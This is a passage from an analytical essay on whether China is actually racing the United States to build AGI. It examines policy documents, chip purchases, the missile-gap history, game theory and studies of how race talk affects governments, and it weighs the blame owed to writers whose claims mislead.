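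The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, is better evidence for the race claim. In it, Beijing promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), no consequential national policy document had mentioned AGI before.

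But the promise takes up less than half a sentence in a plan of about 140 pages. The newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that much of the plan's language on AI repeats the AI+ Initiative nearly word for word. It concludes from the brief, careful mention of AGI that the Chinese government is still thinking mostly about nearer-term applications. The government is only "exploring paths" to AGI, so it has probably not chosen one.

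Observers disagree about how enthusiastic Beijing is about AI. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone "remarkably subdued", while Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written shortly before the plan's adoption, describes an "all-in embrace". Both may be right, because a government can commit fully to robots and factory software without aiming at AGI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds that Beijing is putting broad deployment first. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with AI and unmanned systems. This gives American generals good reason to worry, but it isn't a race to AGI either.

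A government may want things it doesn't publish, so its conduct matters more than its published plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, according to Transformer. This is evidence of a race between companies, although some leading Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body and doubt that larger language models will get there. Transformer found no concerted government move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which it considers necessary for a serious state programme. That test may be too strict, since Beijing could instead give the companies money and orders. Still, China's actual leader has not visibly started nationalising AI research, which the fictional one in *AI 2027* does in mid-2026.

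### Money, chips and models

Chinese companies have spent far less on AGI than American ones. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Zhipu is a start-up, unlike Alibaba. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, sees a wider pattern in which American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to reach AGI, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

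A small budget doesn't prove a lack of ambition. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, chips Nvidia had weakened so it could legally sell them in China. As Liu and Widder point out, R1 still came close to its American rivals with a small fraction of the computing power people had assumed was necessary. By March 2026 Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models on one index, Caixin Global reports, and the US Commerce Department estimated that year that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, adds that AI capable of speeding up its own development doesn't yet appear imminent in China. These figures make it believable that China could compete for AGI, but they don't show whether its government is trying to.

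Chip orders are more revealing. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China but allows some sales of the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. In November 2026 Bessent said that the Chinese had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind" in that effort (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government desperate to reach AGI in the next few years would presumably buy the best chips it could get, whereas one that mainly wanted to stop depending on America might accept the delay.

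Chinese companies, however, also rent American chips in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes rules that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November to stop this. Foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers must now identify who is using their machines, and exporters need additional licences to sell chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The department probably would not have issued these rules if Chinese companies had lost interest in American computing power. So the companies seem to be in more of a hurry than the low H200 orders suggest, though it is hard to conclude the same about their government.

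### Rivals who negotiate

Both governments know that they are competing. Liu and Widder report that when DeepSeek released R1, China's state news agency celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front. But a government can know it is competing in AI without believing in a contest for AGI. Steve Hsu, a physicist and long-time China hawk, met Chinese investors, researchers and officials in 2024 and found no interest in an AI arms race. In Gwern Branwen's summary, they were quietly confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough and make more money from it. This is one traveller's impression, reported second-hand and two years old. Hsu also thought the Chinese system was extremely good at pursuing a clear target once the government set one, so a race could start quickly.

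The American government doesn't perfectly fit the description of a racer either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Rendall and colleagues take the permission to sell H200s as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing, and they note that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. American companies are plainly trying to build AGI and Trump plainly wants America to win at AI, but whether his government is trying to reach AGI first is less clear than his speeches suggest.

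At the Washington summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed on their channel for AI incidents but, as Berkowitz noted, left it unclear which incidents would count. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

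Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention the military agreement. An analyst quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) thought farm trade was a much easier subject for the two governments than AI or chips.

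The talks are only weak evidence against a race, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms agreements while both were building missiles. Rapley thinks Beijing is happy for America to slow down but has no intention of doing so itself. He adds that this needn't mean China is racing, because he sees America as running sprints and China as running a marathon.

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that Chinese companies want AGI and that Beijing wants to lead in AI, but little evidence that Beijing is trying to reach AGI before the United States. Beijing could have decided in secret to try, but a reporter who states as fact that it is trying claims more than anyone has shown in public.

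### The commission's 793 pages

The members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, who proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, may have been the most influential people to make this mistake. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", and Reuters printed the remark in a short article without challenging it.

The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence to support Helberg's claim on the day the report came out, and found none. He wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report had 793 pages, 344 endnotes and only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that America race to build it. Helberg, who later became an under secretary of state, didn't reply to Lovely's request for comment.

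Lovely also examined China's 2017 plan, the usual source for the claim that China means to dominate AI. The plan's target for 2030 was an AI industry worth a trillion yuan, which Lovely put at about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. One market forecast for 2030 gave China $155 billion and the United States $224 billion. Lovely thought the target looked like ordinary industrial policy, far from the explosive growth that some forecasters expect from AGI. He also found embarrassing errors in the commission's report. It referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI a model. It defined AGI both as AI that is at least as good as humans and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, so it is unclear what its Manhattan Project was supposed to build.

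One reader doubted that China was racing but still thought Lovely's criticism was badly flawed. The reader argued that a public plan from 2017 was useless as a guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, since almost everyone had changed their minds about AI by then. The reader added that Lovely complained about missing evidence but supplied very little himself, and that people who get product names wrong can still be right that AGI would matter enormously.

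Lovely answered that he had also cited newer material, including a Communist Party document from July 2024 that one expert read as a sign that top leaders were concerned about AI safety. He thought the errors showed that the commission had been careless. He also argued that if a commission with such resources couldn't find evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, that was fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one.

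The reader was right about the 2017 plan. Lovely's last argument is also weaker than he thought, because the commission's failure to find evidence is informative only if it looked for some, and he had found remarkably little analysis of China's intentions in its report. The missing evidence is therefore better evidence about the commission than about China, but the commission's conduct is what matters in deciding whether its members deserve blame. They recommended a wartime effort against a rival without publishing any reason to think the rival was making one, and apparently without asking an expert on the subject to read the draft.

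### False claims and honest mistakes

How much a speaker is to blame for saying something false depends on what she knew and how hard she tried to find out. When Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", he might have known that there was no such project, which would have made the warning a lie. He might have heard a rumour and passed it on as fact, which would have been careless. Or he might have had a good source who turned out to be wrong, which would have been an honest mistake. The warning could have alarmed the officials equally in all three cases.

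An honest mistake requires reasonable care as well as sincerity. Helberg may have been entirely sincere, but a commissioner who wants the country to start a Manhattan Project ought to check his claims more carefully than someone in casual conversation. If he was relying on secret intelligence, he could have said so without revealing it. An analyst who read the Five-Year Plan in March 2026 and wrote that Beijing was "probably" starting to pursue AGI in earnest would be much easier to excuse, even if she was wrong, provided she mentioned how little the plan contains about it.

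The speaker would also have to correct her claim once she learned it was false. If she let people go on believing it, she could no longer call it an honest mistake.

A careless speaker can also say something true. If Chinese archives opened in 2050 and showed that Beijing had a secret AGI programme in 2024, Helberg's remark would have been true. If he had good evidence for it, he deserves credit. If he was guessing, he was lucky, like a doctor who prescribes the right drug without examining the patient. We would be glad the patient recovered but would still not trust the doctor to treat us.

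### True claims that mislead

"China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan" is a true headline. Someone who read only that would probably imagine a national programme with laboratories and a budget. The post below it corrects this impression by quoting the single clause and pointing out how short it is. A journalist who ran the headline without the correction would have written nothing false, but she would knowingly have left her readers with a false belief.

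Race stories often mislead by giving true evidence about the wrong thing. A writer can mention Alibaba's ambition to build AGI in a sentence about what "China" wants, or put Beijing's goal of leading in AI by 2030 beside a paragraph on superintelligence. If a reader objects, the writer can say that every sentence was accurate and the reader jumped to conclusions. This would be a fair answer to an expert, but most readers don't read Chinese policy documents and rely on the writer to know which facts matter.

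People who deny the race can also mislead with true statements. It is still accurate to write that the AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI, but since March 2026, anyone who writes this and leaves out the Five-Year Plan is hiding the best evidence for the other side. Transformer mentions both. Quoting Xi on human control of AI without adding that Beijing shows no sign of slowing down would also be misleadingly reassuring.

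One way to judge whether an accurate claim is misleading is to imagine adding the facts the speaker left out. If a reasonable reader would then give up the conclusion, and the speaker knew those facts, the speaker is to blame for misleading people. Including the missing facts is usually easy. For example, "Beijing's new plan mentions AGI for the first time, in half a sentence" takes no longer to read than the alarming version.

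### Claims that come true later

Suppose a man tells his friend that a colleague hates him. It isn't true, but the friend believes it and becomes cold and suspicious. After a year the colleague does hate the friend, and the man says, "I told you so." He has no right to say this, because he was wrong when he made the claim, and the hatred he now offers as proof is a harm he helped to cause.

The "missile gap" may have worked similarly. In the late 1950s American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and was used to justify a huge military build-up. As Lovely recounts, new intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, when America had dozens. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union did have more intercontinental missiles than the United States.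 Historians can argue about how far the American build-up caused this, but the later Soviet lead did not make the claim true in 1960.

The same goes for Helberg's remark, which was about 2024. If Beijing became alarmed by American talk and spending and began racing to AGI in 2028, that would not vindicate him, because it would not change what China was doing in 2024 or give him evidence he lacked then. This would be true even if American talk had played no part in Beijing's decision. If it had, his position would be harder to defend, because he would be citing a race he had helped start as proof that he was right.

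The Five-Year Plan offers little support for this defense of him, because its mention of AGI came sixteen months after his remark and is poor evidence of what Beijing was doing when he spoke. Critics of the race narrative should be equally careful, since nobody has shown that American talk led China to mention AGI in the plan. Rendall and colleagues suggest only that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

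Forecasts are different because they are about the future from the start. If someone said in 2024 that China *would* race to AGI, and in 2028 it does, the forecast was true even if it helped cause the race. But a forecaster who influences events can't use a correct forecast as proof of good judgement as a weather forecaster can, because rain doesn't depend on what people say about it. We would have to ask whether China would have raced if nobody had listened to him. If it wouldn't have, being right doesn't excuse his part in the race.

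It could be hard to tell a claim that was true all along from one that became true. Historians would need to know when China's leaders made their decision and what reasons they gave one another. A secret order from 2023 would support the people who said in 2024 that China was racing, while minutes from 2027 in which officials quoted American speeches would support their critics. In the meantime, writers could help by dating their claims and by saying what they think China is doing now before predicting what it will do next.

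## Does talk of a race make states race?

If China starts racing to AGI in a few years, critics of the race narrative will blame American talk of a race, and the people who talked that way will answer that China would have raced anyway. To judge who is right, we would need to know how talk could start a race and whether it ever has.

### How a false belief comes true

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay of that name. He applied the idea to bank runs and to countries that expect to fight each other. Each country answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps cause one.

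People who use the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" often forget that the belief must be false at first and must itself cause the behaviour that makes it true. If Beijing decides in 2028 to race to AGI because its workforce is shrinking, earlier claims that it was racing will have come true, but they won't have caused the race. Merton also recognised that a prophecy can defeat itself. For example, a forecast of a disastrous race might frighten two governments into signing a treaty that prevents it.

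Merton explained how a belief can come true, but not why peaceful governments would so readily suspect each other of hostile aims. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A navy that can protect its own country's trade can also blockade a neighbour, so the neighbour may see a threat even if none is intended. Jervis thought this problem was worst when attack was easier than defence and when nobody could tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Both conditions may hold for AI. A data centre looks the same from outside whatever its owner is using it for, and anyone who believes that a year's lead in superintelligence would be decisive also believes that attackers have the advantage.

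Later scholars often define the dilemma more narrowly. Yoder and Haynes, who studied it in laboratory experiments, describe states with benign intentions that come into conflict because of "misplaced distrust". JOP Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* traces it to a state that mistakes a rival's defensive behaviour for an attack. On these definitions, accurate reporting ought to help, since the trouble starts with a mistake. But in Jervis's account, a government may judge its rival's intentions correctly and still arm because the rival could have a different leader in ten years, a fear that accurate reporting cannot correct.

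### A game with two governments

A simple game shows how a report could tip a government into racing. The numbers are made up to illustrate the logic. Two governments each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each result to the government that is choosing.

| Its choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
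| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, so each government's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to race. If a government puts that probability at *p*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Racing is better when *p* exceeds one third.

Suppose American officials put the chance that China will race at 25 per cent. Holding back is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so they hold back. Then they read a report that China is racing. They don't entirely believe it, but they raise their estimate to 40 per cent. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race. The report's author has changed only what the officials believe, without recommending anything.

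If the report was false, the American officials have made a mistake. Once Chinese officials see America racing, they will race too, so the report will come true and each country will get 2 when it could have had 4. But if China really was racing, the report was useful, because America would have got 0 by holding back and now gets 2.

A false report that China is racing can lead China to start racing, even if no Chinese official believes it. Chinese officials know whether their own country is racing, but they can learn from the report that Washington thinks it is. They then have good reason to expect Washington to race, and may decide to start first.

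Promoters can also change the payoffs. Suppose a speaker persuades American officials that racing alone would bring so much power that it is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5 − 3*p*, which is always more than 4 − 4*p*, so America races even if it has proof that China is holding back. A government convinced that it must win is therefore much harder to reassure later than one that is only frightened.

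Describing a race can change payoffs as well as beliefs, so we can't distinguish it from promoting a race by saying that one changes beliefs and the other changes payoffs. "Whoever loses is finished" is a factual claim, but it can make being left behind look worse. If it lowers the value of that outcome from 0 to minus 4, America will race when it thinks the chance that China is racing is above one seventh, or about 14 per cent. At the original estimate of 25 per cent, America would have held back before, but now it races. A forecaster who writes that second place is worthless can have this effect without urging anyone to win.

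### When talk makes no difference

Most reports would not change a government's choice in this game. With the original payoffs, a government that raises its estimate from 5 to 20 per cent still holds back, and one that raises it from 50 to 65 per cent was already racing. A government that can't get enough chips can't race, however frightened it is. Repetition shouldn't matter much either, because an official who has read "AI race" many times learns little about China from reading it again. In practice, repetition may still make a claim feel true, but the game doesn't account for that effect.

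A government may also have better information than the press. President Eisenhower did during the "missile gap" scare, which took hold after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. The next month a committee of outside advisers warned him that the Soviets might soon be far ahead in missiles. The columnist Joseph Alsop and Senator Stuart Symington took up the warning, while Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes, and they did not show the missiles. He approved some increases and resisted pressure for much larger ones, though critics attacked him for it until he left office.

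In February 1961, weeks after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and satellite photographs had confirmed this by September. The administration still kept building missiles, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that America wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He also thought the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

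McNamara's speech is the best historical evidence for the critics of race talk, because he had run the build-up himself. It suggests that a mistaken description can help start an arms race, and that the correction may come too late. But Alsop and Symington were campaigning for more missiles, so they were doing more than describing a race. Sputnik also showed everyone that the Soviets could build a powerful rocket, and Americans would have been frightened even if Alsop had written nothing.

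Talk may matter more with AI than it did with missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that people are bad at measuring what it can do. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the people inside are building AGI or a shopping assistant, so officials may depend more on what they read.

### What changed in Washington

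*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026), the research behind Transformer's history, investigates the effect of race talk on American policy. It traces speeches, lobbying and government decisions from 2017 to 2025. This method can show who said what before each decision, but not what the government would have decided without that talk.

The clearest link between race talk and policy is the National Security Commission on AI. In 2021 it asked for a five-fold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and to that equipment. WIRED, as cited by Transformer, reported that a few officials who had overlapped at a Washington think tank and in the White House science office did much of the work on the controls. One of them, Jason Matheny, had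 also worked at the commission.

So a warning, a recommendation and a policy followed one another within two years, with some of the same people involved. The commission may have persuaded the government, or people who already wanted controls may have written a report saying so and then taken jobs in which they could impose them. Either way, the commission went beyond describing a race and recommended a policy. Talk of a race to AGI can only partly explain the first controls, because they came out a month before ChatGPT, and senior officials became increasingly worried about AGI after its release.

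People have also used the race story to argue for opposite policies. Biden officials argued that America would win by keeping its best chips from China, while the chipmaker Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology to the world. David Sacks preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips rather than Chinese ones. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration and used the rivalry to justify everything it asked for, including looser copyright rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, said it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

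Race talk may have plenty of influence, but it is hard to trace to any one decision. The same argument can be used equally well to justify selling chips or banning their sale, so it probably didn't determine either choice. It may have had more effect on how urgently officials acted and how easily they could dismiss people who wanted neither.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examined a narrower use of the story, the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without "European-style regulations". AI companies made the same argument in their submissions. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state laws could weaken America's lead, and Google wanted federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models.

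Abiri shows that politicians and companies use race claims as arguments. It is less clear whether the arguments worked. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said America needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but it never became law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Opponents had said the bill would help China, but Newsom's main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

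Trump promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, long before anyone had heard of DeepSeek's R1 model. He revoked it on his first day back in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks said the model proved Trump right because it showed how close the race was, so the race gave the administration a good reason for a decision it had already made.

Abiri finds something similar in China. In July 2023 Chinese regulators published rules for generative AI that were looser than their draft. They dropped a general licence requirement and a demand for accuracy that companies could hardly have met, but kept security assessments and political controls on content. Some scholars think Beijing wanted to give its companies an advantage over foreign rivals. It may equally have wanted economic growth, and Abiri admits that outsiders have to guess at Beijing's motives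 from its public statements and successive drafts. Looser rules let companies that want AGI go faster, but loosening them is not the same as racing to AGI in either country.

### What reaches Beijing

Chinese officials notice American race talk. The day after Trump said in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, the state-run *Global Times* attacked Washington's "race mind-set" in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). The article quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman who condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and a Fudan University scholar who said that the wish to contain China was pushing safety aside in American policy.

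The spokesman was responding to rhetoric like Dario Amodei's. Beijing disliked that his call for a slowdown aimed to keep America's lead. Nobody Chen quoted said that China should speed up in response, and an industry analyst said only that America could not hold China back. State media is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders say in private, so the article shows little more than that they hear the talk and dislike it.

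Race talk could also weaken people in China who want to be careful. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it comes from someone in a position to know, and the effect is plausible. A Chinese official who proposes slowing down now has to explain why China should do so when America has announced that it won't. But this was a government declaring its own intentions, and a reporter describing a race would not have had the same authority.

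Xiao, writing from Beijing, makes a related argument that officials who think of AI as a race tend to see even a rival's precautions as hostile moves, and that this suspicion can breed more suspicion. She worries especially about accidents. If a Chinese AI system malfunctioned and disrupted an American network, Washington might mistake the malfunction for an attack. Her argument is plausible, but she offers no data, and distrust between the two countries has many other causes.

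Chinese discussion of Western writing about AI seems to leave out much of its race talk. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western works: Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", *AI 2027*, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* and *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Rivalry with China is central to all four, but only 43 per cent of the Chinese sources mentioned it, nearly always in passing. The share was 60 per cent for *AI 2027* and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay.

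Chinese writers often left out the rivalry on purpose. One popular technology account summarised *AI 2027* with a timeline that omitted China. A financial news service translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. The writers were probably censoring themselves, though they may also have thought their readers cared more about the technology than about geopolitics. Coverage of each text probably reached more than a million people, and 85 per cent of the sources took no position on what they reported.

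This counts against the claim that China learned to race from Western forecasts, because the version most of these readers saw was a warning about powerful AI. But the originals are freely available in China, and officials who read English can find everything in them about the Communist Party. Most of the sources also included the prediction that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, which could make a government want it even if nobody mentioned America.

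### Spying, sanctions and Chinese newspapers

The most thorough study of how American behaviour changes Chinese technology policy, *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025), concerns computer networks and chips more than AI. It analyses about half a million science and technology articles published in more than 650 Chinese newspapers between 2005 and 2021. Many Chinese ministries and party bodies have their own newspapers, so the researchers could follow an idea as it spread through the state. They then checked whether laws and policy documents changed in the same way.

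They found two sharp changes in Chinese newspaper coverage. In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, the newspapers began writing much more about network security and "data sovereignty". The following year China set up a high-level group on network security, chaired by Xi, and in 2016 it passed a network security law. In April 2018, the United States banned American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that depended on them. That same month the newspapers began using the language of self-reliance and warned against letting foreigners "choke" China.

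Official policy again followed, with party and state documents beginning to call for a "whole-of-nation system" in which government, companies and laboratories would work together on technologies that China could not safely buy abroad. A serious state race to AGI would need something like this, but self-reliance in chips is a much older and broader aim.

Tan and colleagues think the two shocks changed Chinese officials' minds, and their quotations from Chinese newspapers support this. Henry Farrell, one of the researchers, is more cautious in Programmable Mutter's *Why China is going it alone on technology*. He writes that the evidence is correlational and that nobody can observe a world in which America left ZTE alone. China might eventually have reached the same policy.

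The ZTE ban was an action, and a company that can't buy parts knows it has a problem whether or not journalists write about it. So the second turn supports the security dilemma but gives little support to the claim that words alone start races. Some of the influence critics attribute to race talk may have come from the sanctions that accompanied it.

Snowden's case is probably the best evidence that accurate reporting, without any promotion, can alter what a great power does. American agencies had been spying on foreign networks for years before newspapers published the evidence in 2013. The reporters weren't urging China to build its own technology, yet China appears to have changed course because of what they revealed. But Snowden's documents contained secrets that the Chinese government had good reason to care about, whereas a reporter who calls the rivalry over AI a race reveals no such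 secrets.

Academic descriptions can reach a rival too. Farrell and Abraham Newman's 2019 paper on "weaponized interdependence" explained how countries that control the centres of global networks can use those networks against others. ChinAI's *Weaponized Interdependence in Chinese cyberstrategy discussions* reports that Chinese strategists took up the idea. By then the United States had used the tactic on ZTE, so the strategists may have learned a name for something China had already experienced.

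### Experiments on readers

Unlike historians, experimenters can give similar people different texts and compare their answers. Few researchers have done this with the AI race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an American experiment from 2018. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the U.S. and China both investing billions of dollars. Some then read one of three short news articles, while a control group read none.

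One article quoted a National Security Council official and urged America to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone. People then said how much they agreed that America should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the arms race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

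Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, while the official's call to stay ahead did little. On this evidence, warning the public against a race is easier than promoting one. But these were single short articles, and readers may have forgotten them by the next day. The official's call may also have added little because everyone, including the control group, had just read that a race was beginning. Since everyone read that description, the experiment can't show what effect it had on its own.

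People also didn't see investment and cooperation as opposites. The correlation between their answers to the two questions was only −0.05, so support for investing in military AI barely predicted support for working with China.

An experiment in China came closer to testing the effect of describing a race. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded some internet users of US-China competition in AI and others of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders described the rivalry without calling on readers to win it. People who read them became more willing to share their personal data with private companies and more likely to see data as important to Chinese companies' success in AI. The effect on sharing appeared mainly among men and people with a college education, and the researchers think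 nationalism explains it.

Lee and colleagues registered their plan before the experiment, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards. Their finding is a reason to doubt that mentioning the rivalry is harmless, because doing so seems to have made people want to help their side. But being willing to share data is very different from wanting a race to AGI, and even more different from being able to order one. The reminders also referred to a real rivalry that the participants already knew about.

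Ordinary polls show how far Americans accept the race story after years of hearing it, though they can't separate the story's effect from other causes. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly agrees with the White House. Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June, found that 22 per cent thought it not too important or not at all important for America to lead the world in developing AI. But when voters were given an explicit choice in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Many Americans want their country to be ahead, but not on just any terms, and their politicians may be misjudging them.

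Election forecasts are a useful comparison because forecasters say who will probably win, usually without telling anyone how to vote. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested how such forecasts affect readers. A small lead in the polls can become a very high probability of winning, and many people confused the two. Probability forecasts made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote. In survey data from 2016, people who expected a decisive result were also less likely to report having voted.

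So a pure description can change behaviour, and how the forecaster presents it matters. But the direction of the effect gives less support to critics of race talk. Westwood and his co-authors found that forecasts tend to hurt the candidate who is ahead, because that candidate's supporters think they can stay at home. By the same reasoning, a forecast that America will easily beat China could make Americans relax, while calling the race "neck and neck" could make them hurry. The comparison is limited, though, because a voter who stays at home loses very little if she is wrong, while a government has intelligence agencies and much more at stake.

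### The missing comparison

No study has yet separated the effect that describing an AI race has on governments from the effects of promoting one and of the rivalry itself. The three nearly always increase together. When DeepSeek released R1, journalists wrote more about a race, companies demanded help in winning it, and officials had a new reason to worry about China. Any of these could have caused any change in American policy in the following months.

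A survey could cheaply separate the effects on opinion of the facts about American and Chinese AI, the word "race", and the call to win. One group would read nothing about China. A second would read an accurate account of what each country was spending on AI and what its government said it wanted. A third would read the same account with the word "race" in it, and a fourth would also read that America must win. Comparing each group with the one before it would show the effect of what had been added. GovAI recommended part of this work, research on how accurate information about the two countries' abilities affects opinion.

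Such a survey should include congressional staff and Pentagon officials, who are harder to recruit than the public and more likely to guess what the researchers are testing. It would also need a Chinese version, preferably with Chinese officials, and their government is unlikely to allow one.

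## When foreseen effects make a writer share the blame

Suppose somebody ran that survey, repeated it with officials in both countries, and found that describing an AI race makes governments slightly more willing to run one. The reporters and forecasters who had described the race would then have contributed to it, but they might still not deserve blame. When a weather forecaster predicts ice, some people go out to buy salt, and in a big enough city he can foresee that one of them will slip on the way. Nobody blames him, because he didn't want anyone to fall, his forecast kept many more people safe, and he had no safer way to tell them about the ice.

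A writer who describes an AI race can usually say she didn't want one either, but it is less clear that she can say the rest.

### Intending harm and foreseeing it

Many philosophers think it matters a great deal whether a person intended a harm or only foresaw it. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to defend killing in self-defence. The entry illustrates the doctrine with two bomber pilots. One attacks a military target, knowing that his bombs will also kill civilians. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's will. Many people think only the second pilot acts wrongly.

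A traditional version of the doctrine has four conditions:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person doesn't want the bad effect, and would avoid it if she could achieve the good effect without it.
3. The bad effect is not her means of achieving the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

A reporter who writes that China's Five-Year Plan mentions AGI can probably meet all four conditions. Her readers learn about the plan by reading the article, so she doesn't need any official to panic. A lobbyist who exaggerates the plan to frighten Congress into funding his company fails the third condition, because he uses the fear to get the money.

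It is harder to judge an editor who puts "AI race" in a headline because alarmed people click on it. She wants the alarm but not the race it might encourage. Nobody has found a reliable way to separate what a person intends from what merely comes along with it, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of closeness. The editor's excuse gets weaker the more directly alarm leads to racing.

Research by the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people also tend to think an effect was intended when they disapprove of what the person did. Suppose a man diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a workman. Most of us would say he only foresaw the death if he did it to save five other people, but we are more inclined to say he meant to kill the workman if he did it to save a rare wildflower. We should therefore be suspicious when people who hate the idea of an AI race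 are sure that a forecaster wanted one. A fairer test is whether she would have thought her work a failure if no government had reacted by racing.

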